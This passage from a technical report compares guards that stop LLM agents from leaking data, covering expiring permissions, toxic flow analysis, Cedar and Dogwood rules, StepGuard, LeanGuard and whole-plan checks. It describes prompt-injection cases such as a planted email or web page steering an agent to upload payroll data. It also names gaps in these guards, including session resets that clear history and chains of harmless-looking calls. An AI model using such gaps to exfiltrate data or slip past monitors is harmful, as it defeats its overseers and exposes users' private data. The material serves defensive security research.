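| Each permission from first use to the end | 13.00 | 13.00 | 3 of 3 |
| Each permission for one step | 0 | 0 | 0 of 3 |

The model tried to send the planted email in all 12 attack runs. The three policies with lasting permissions allowed the email every time, even though two of them had granted only the permissions the task needed. The single-step policy blocked it every time, and the agent still completed its work in all 24 runs.

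This shows how expiring permissions can stop a leak, but not how often they would. Yu and colleagues used one model, one email task and one planted text, and all three seeds gave the same sequence of actions. They also told the single-step policy exactly which permission each step needed, so its scores of zero in the simulation follow from its design. Each permission covered a whole action, such as sending, without limiting the recipient, so the policy wouldn't have stopped the planted text from changing the address of the approved email.

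An approved plan can supply the information that Yu and colleagues had to provide by hand. For Plan B, the guard can allow the agent to read the changelog only during step 1 and to contact files.example.net only during step 3. For Plan C, the guard can end access to the payroll before it opens the upload connection. But the payroll data stays in the agent's context, so the context has to keep its Sensitive label after the permission to read the file ends.

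## Whole-plan checks compared with checks on each action

A guard can decide at four points:

- before any task, on the set of tools the agent has
- before the first step, on the whole plan, as SPA and CaMeLoT do
- before each step, on that action alone
- before each step, on that action and the record of earlier ones

A guard can apply the same labels and rules at several of these points, but how much information the guard has and how much the agent has already done will differ.

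### Checking the tools before any task

Toxic flow analysis looks for possible leaks before the agent is given a task. Invariant Labs (2025), by then the research division of the security company Snyk, published the method two months after its attack on the GitHub server. The analysis graphs the orders in which an agent could use its tools and labels each tool with properties such as how trustworthy its output is, how sensitive its data is, and whether it could send data out. It then searches the graph for sequences of tool use that would break security and scores them.

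Suppose an agent can make web requests, read files and upload files. A web page may contain planted instructions, the file tool can open the payroll, and the upload tool can send it out. The analysis should warn about this combination, which in effect automates Willison's test for the lethal trifecta. It would give the same warning before Plan A and before the harmless Plan B, because both use the same tools.

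The owner can respond by removing a tool or dividing the work between two agents, one that reads the payroll and one that publishes files. Each new tool requires another scan, since it may create a new path. Invariant Labs points out that an agent may use any combination of its tools, and 20 tools have over a million possible combinations.

Invariant Labs released the analysis as an early preview in MCP-scan, a program that examines the MCP servers installed on a user's machine. The announcement gives no figures for missed leaks or false alarms. In November 2025, the technology consultancy Thoughtworks put the method in its "Assess" category, for techniques worth exploring. Its *Toxic flow analysis for AI* (2025) describes the method as promising but at an early stage.

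The warning is reliable only if the tools are marked correctly, and a malicious tool may hide what it does. Ravindran and Deochake's system, ToolGuardian, therefore also vets each tool before an agent may use it. It reads the tool's description, traces its system calls and runs it with imitation services. The researchers tested it on 16 tools, eight of which were altered versions with hidden malicious behaviour. Using these checks, ToolGuardian classified 14 of the 16 correctly, although it placed restrictions on all eight harmless tools. When the researchers added source code analysis, it caught one more malicious tool but rejected two harmless ones.

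Vetting tools one at a time can't reveal a dangerous combination. In one example, a database tool and a GitHub tool both pass vetting, and ToolGuardian stops the agent only at run time, when the agent tries to send database records to GitHub.

### Checking each action on its own

The usual way to check a single action is an allowlist, a set of rules for which calls may run. Cedar, a policy language from Amazon Web Services (AWS), is an example. *Cedar* (2024) presents it as a fast language for access rules that software can analyse. Each request names who is acting, what they want to do and to which resource. As *How We Built Cedar* (2024) explains, Cedar denies a request if no `permit` rule matches it or if any `forbid` rule does. A simplified rule for uploads could be:

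```
permit (principal, action == Action::"upload_file", resource)
when { context.input.host == "files.example.net" };
```

This rule allows the uploads in Plans A, B and C. A stricter rule could block them all, but no per-action check can distinguish Plan A from Plan B.

In return for this limit, Cedar is predictable: the same request always gets the same answer, and a solver can prove that two sets of rules allow exactly the same requests. An organisation can therefore tidy up its rules without accidentally granting new access. However, if a rule causes an error, Cedar ignores it, so a faulty `forbid` rule may not block anything.

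AWS uses Cedar in AgentCore, its service for running agents. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), a gateway between the agent and its tools checks each request against the rules. Staff can write the rules in ordinary language, and the service converts them into Cedar. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) also describes converting instructions into rules, and notes that authorising each request separately doesn't suit workflows that depend on the order of actions.

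An allowlist can differ for each task. In *Progent* (2025), a language model writes rules from the user's request and can update them after a tool returns a result. If the user asks only for a payroll summary, the rules might leave out the upload tool, and Progent would then block the last step of Plan A. If the user asks to publish the changelog, the rules would include the tool. This separates Plans A and B by what the user wants, but Progent doesn't track where summary.txt came from. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) identifies two weaknesses: the guarantees depend on correct and complete rules, and planted text in a tool's result may cause an update that loosens the rules.

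A guard can also limit what the agent receives. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) presents a proxy that uses Cedar rules and can remove records or fields from a tool's response. For Plan A, the proxy could return the payroll without the salary column, so the upload would contain no salaries.

The proxy was tested with four models on imitation versions of two business systems, Jira and ServiceNow. A run failed if protected data reached the agent or appeared in its answer, or if a forbidden change went through. In the main comparison, the proxy cut the failure rate from 57.6% to 0.2%. Agents also fulfilled fewer requests with it, 60.9% instead of 79.1%, but many of the requests fulfilled without the proxy had exposed protected data. The share of requests fulfilled without such a failure rose by about 22 percentage points.

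Removing fields has limits. In four runs, the agent worked out a protected value that it had never received. A payroll summary also often needs the salaries, so those fields can't always be removed. Millstone and colleagues acknowledge that a permitted read followed by an ordinary send can then leak data without any attacker, and their tests don't cover rules about sequences. In *STAC*, Li, He and colleagues (2025) found that chains of individually harmless-looking calls reached a harmful goal in 91.2% of tests on average.

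### A learned guard for each step

*StepGuard* presents a small language model that judges each action before it runs. The model also reads the user's request and the earlier steps with their results. This makes it a history-aware check, so it could in principle connect the upload in Plan A to the payroll.

Its training data suits this purpose better than Safiron's. A generator writes a run with one unsafe step, then keeps everything before that step and writes two safe continuations, one where the agent refuses the step and another where it recognises the danger and finds a safe way to continue. A fourth run uses the same tools for a harmless task, so that the model doesn't learn to treat a tool's name as a sign of danger. Training also applies larger corrections to whichever kind of action, safe or unsafe, the model currently misjudges more often.

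The next table compares an agent with and without the guard. For AgentDojo and AgentDyn, harm is the percentage of attacks that succeeded. In AgentHarm, the user asks for something harmful, and harm is a score for how far the agent complied.

| Benchmark | Harm, no guard | Harm, StepGuard | Tasks completed, no guard | Tasks completed, StepGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 25.1 | 1.2 | 89.7% | 90.7% |
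| AgentDyn | 21.2 | 9.3 | 73.3% | 66.7% |
| AgentHarm | 22.8 | 3.4 | 70.9% | 52.8% |

StepGuard works well on AgentDojo, but on AgentHarm it reduces the harmless work the agent completes by a quarter. In a separate test on 100 complete, human-labelled runs, it correctly flagged 88% of the unsafe runs but also wrongly flagged 24% of the safe ones. These tests combine many kinds of harm, so they don't show how often StepGuard would catch a chain like Plan A.

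Safiron, which was trained on whole plans, again did worse on single steps. It averaged 65.3% accuracy across two single-step benchmarks, compared with 84.8% for StepGuard.

### Rules about what the agent has already done

Dogwood adds conditions about earlier events to Cedar. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) reports on its release, and AgentCore already enforces Dogwood rules under the name temporal policies. The order rule for the payroll file could look like this in simplified form:

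```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"upload_file", resource)
when temporal {
  formerly within 24h Action::"read_file"::request{
    eventResource: resource,
    input.path: "/work/payroll.csv"
  }
};
```

Once the agent requests the payroll file, the guard denies every upload for 24 hours. This stops the uploads in Plans A and C and doesn't affect Plan B. The rule follows an example in AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* that prevents two actions from happening within the same two minutes. That example needs a second rule for the opposite order, but a leak rule doesn't, because an upload that finished before the read can't contain what the agent read.

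The word `request` in the rule matters because AgentCore records one event when it authorises a call and another when the tool returns. InfoQ recounts AWS's example of an agent that may transfer at most $5,000 and sends three transfers of $2,000 at once. A rule that adds up completed transfers allows all three because none has finished yet, while a rule that adds up requests denies the third. A leak rule that counted only completed copies could have the same gap if an agent copied the payroll and uploaded the copy at the same moment.

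The history also has to last long enough. According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, a rule can look back at most 24 hours and only within one session, and the calling software chooses the session's identifier. AWS warns that a caller can reset a limit on the number of calls by starting a new session. A leak rule has the same weakness, since an agent could write the payroll summary in one session and upload it in the next. Changing a temporal policy also ends the active sessions, and the new ones start with an empty history even if summary.txt is still on the disk. A label stored with the file would avoid both problems.

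Checks that rely on a history of events have other drawbacks. According to InfoQ, they can take longer as the history grows, and Cedar's solver can't analyse temporal conditions. AWS intends the open-source version for testing only. A production version needs trusted timestamps, durable storage and strict separation between customers' records, because the checks are unreliable if the history is wrong.

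*Sapien* (2026) takes the opposite approach and lists the sequences an agent may follow. A call can run only if the earlier calls plus the new one form the beginning of a permitted sequence. Suppose an agent may read the payroll, write a summary and notify the user. Sapien would allow the first two steps of Plan A, which match this sequence, and block only the upload. No history-aware check can distinguish Plan A from its harmless counterpart before the third step, because their histories are the same until then.

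ToolGuardian's tests give an idea of what rules about history contribute. Ravindran and Deochake removed the rules about combinations, such as the one against network use after sensitive access, from the ordinary Python version. Without them, it still got all 12 single-call scenarios right but wrongly allowed four of the eight multi-step ones.

### LeanGuard's results

*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) combines rules about past events with current facts from the application, such as whether a customer owns an order. A rule can require that a condition held at the previous relevant event, that an event happened earlier, or that a condition has held ever since an event. LeanGuard records each approved call before the tool starts, so calls already under way count towards its limits. If it lacks a fact or a rule causes an error, it denies the call, whereas Cedar would ignore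 the faulty rule. A proof in Lean shows that LeanGuard's decisions always match the formal meaning of its rules.

The LeanGuard tests used five models from Qwen, an open family. On τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark, agents made at least 33 calls that the rules forbid when they had no guard, and none with LeanGuard. Agents that received an explanation of each refusal completed 70.9% of tasks, compared with 72.7% without a guard, a difference that could be due to chance.

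On DTap, a benchmark of attacks, LeanGuard reduced the success rate of attacks through the user's own prompt from 57.9% to 5.9%, and of attacks planted in content the agent read from 22.3% to 3.8%. But the share of harmless tasks the agents completed also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%, because they had no permission to change anything during the test, which also made attacks easier to prevent.

The telecom tasks are better evidence because few of them require changes. On these tasks, harmless completion stayed at about 75%, while successful attacks through the prompt fell from 55.1% to 2.4%.

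LeanGuard can't stop harm caused by the agent's written reply, because the reply isn't a tool call. For example, the agent can leak the payroll without uploading anything if the person reading the reply has no right to see it. SPA covers this case by making "show something to the user" a step of the plan with its own rule.

### Plans A to F at the four points

Suppose the agent can read files under /work, write files under /work/tmp and run build.py. It can also send files and web requests to files.example.net and to an approved storage host. Only the storage host may receive Sensitive data.

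The plan check uses the flow rule and gives the context label to any text the agent will write during the run. An interpreter makes the agent follow the approved plan. The history-aware check applies the context label to every call.

| Plan | Tool set | Whole plan | Action alone | Action with history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: upload a payroll summary | Warns: the tools can read private files and send data out | Rejects: the uploaded file comes from the payroll | Allows: the paths and host are permitted | Blocks the upload: the agent has read the payroll |
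| B: upload a changelog summary | Warns: same tools as Plan A | Accepts: the source is public | Allows: the upload is identical to Plan A's | Allows: the agent has read nothing Sensitive |
| C: count payroll rows, upload the changelog | Warns: same tools as Plan A | Accepts: the uploaded file is public | Allows: the paths and host are permitted | Blocks the upload, wrongly: the agent has read the payroll |
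| D: read the payroll, send text the agent writes | Warns: a web request can carry private data | Rejects: the agent will write the text after reading the payroll | Allows: the host is permitted | Blocks the request: the agent has read the payroll |
| E: run build.py | Warns: a script may read files and send data | Asks a person: the effects are undeclared | Allows: build.py is on the list | Asks a person: the history doesn't show what the script will do |
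| F: upload a payroll summary to approved storage | Warns: same tools as Plan A | Accepts: the host may receive Sensitive data | Allows: the host is permitted | Allows: the host may receive Sensitive data |

Plan C shows an advantage of checking the whole plan. The agent chose the changelog and the host before it read the payroll, so the payroll can't have influenced that choice. A guard that receives the upload request only after the agent has read the payroll can't rule out that influence. The guard could accept Plan C if the agent kept the payroll in a variable that the planning model never reads, as FIDES does.

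Both checks may be wrong about Plan D, since the text could be harmless. Observing the script, as Tether does, could show whether Plan E exfiltrates data, and knowing the receiving account would show whether Plan F does.

### When stopping only the upload is too late

The plan check stops Plan A before its first step, and the history-aware check stops it at the third. Either way, files.example.net receives nothing. With the history-aware check, however, the payroll is already in the agent's context and a copy is in /work/tmp/summary.txt when the plan is stopped.

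That copy is a problem if other people can open the temporary folder, or if a later session has no record of where the file came from and can upload it. If only this agent can reach the folder and the guard deletes the copy, little harm remains.

The difference is larger when an earlier step can't be undone. Suppose a longer version of Plan A emails a download link to 200 customers before it uploads the file. A history-aware guard would stop the upload, but the customers would already have a broken link. If the plan deleted the original payroll file before uploading the copy, stopping the upload would leave the only copy in a temporary folder. A plan check prevents both problems.

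A late refusal also leaves the agent with a half-finished task, and the agent may keep retrying the refused action. In LeanGuard's tests, one model that received refusals without explanations made 271 blocked calls for 141 different actions, nearly two attempts each. When the guard explained which rule the call had broken, the model made 144 blocked calls for 104 actions. Across all five models, explanations raised the share of denied actions that the agent later carried out correctly from 5.5% to only 9.1%.

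Sankar and colleagues also had software search for a permitted version of each refused call. For 252 refusals caused by a wrong value, such as the wrong payment method for a refund, it found a permitted version in 88 cases, typically within two milliseconds. They ran the search on recorded calls, so no agent has yet used these repairs. Plan A would be harder to repair this way, because swapping in the approved storage host would satisfy the rule but the file might not reach the person the user intended.

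Deciding late also lets the guard work with real values, as with Tether, and check ReAct agents, which have no complete plan.

### Delay, declarations and approvals

A tool scan adds no delay while the agent works, and a plan check adds one delay at the start. The other checks delay every call. StepGuard took about 0.6 seconds per call, which added 2.5 seconds to an average AgentDojo task of 4.22 calls, or 7.24% of the task's total time. Fixed rules usually take much less time. A plan check's main expense is the planning itself, which more than doubled the cost of an airline task in one of Soteria's tests.

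The checks also need different amounts of information. Toxic flow analysis needs a few marks per tool, while a plan check needs the reads, writes, hosts and links of every step. A guard that examines each call can take the paths and hosts from the actual arguments, so it doesn't depend on the agent's account of later steps. But somebody still has to describe the tools. For DTap, Sankar and colleagues used reviewed descriptions of 199 tools. For τ²-bench, a language model helped draft 45 rules and people corrected them. Undeclared effects also remain a problem for a history-aware check. LeanGuard stops any call whose effect it can't determine, such as a general shell command, and these made up 13% of the calls it stopped during DTap attacks.

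If the guard asks a person for approval, each point leads to a different question:

| Decision point | What the person has to decide |
|---|---|
| Tool set | May this agent have both file access and uploads, in every future task? |
| Whole plan | May the agent read payroll.csv, summarise it and upload the summary to files.example.net? |
| Action alone | May the agent upload summary.txt to files.example.net? |
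| Action with history | May the agent upload summary.txt, now that it has read payroll.csv? |

When a person is asked to approve a single action without its history, they don't see the one fact that matters, and they may have to answer a similar question at every step. Including the history gives them that fact, but the question comes mid-task and the agent has to wait for an answer. A person can approve a whole plan in one sitting, but they have to do it before the file exists.

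### False alarms when leaks are rare

Leaks are probably rare among the plans that an organisation's agents submit, which makes even a small error rate expensive. Suppose, purely for illustration, that agents submit a million plans and 100 of them would leak data. If the guard wrongly flags 5% of the harmless plans, the number of false alarms is:

```
(1,000,000 - 100) × 0.05 = 49,995
```

The guard would therefore raise about 50,000 false alarms. Even if it also caught all 100 leaks, only about one alarm in 500 would be real. At two minutes per alarm, people would spend nearly 1,700 hours reviewing them. For half of the alarms to be real, the guard could wrongly flag only about one harmless plan in 10,000.

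A 5% error rate is not unusually high. Tether blocked 4.7% of harmless runs, and Safiron flagged about 7% of harmless plans on its own benchmark.

Checking every call can cause more false alarms because the guard has more chances to be wrong. If it wrongly flags 5% of harmless calls and each task has four calls, the share of harmless tasks with at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 18.5%. This assumes that the errors are independent. In practice, several may fall on the same task, which would lower the share.

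The kind of check also affects how easily people can reduce false alarms. A fixed rule makes the same mistake every time, so if it rejects a legitimate nightly backup, it will do so every night. Correcting the storage host's limit once then prevents hundreds of false alarms a year. A language model's mistakes are less consistent, so correcting one may not prevent the others.
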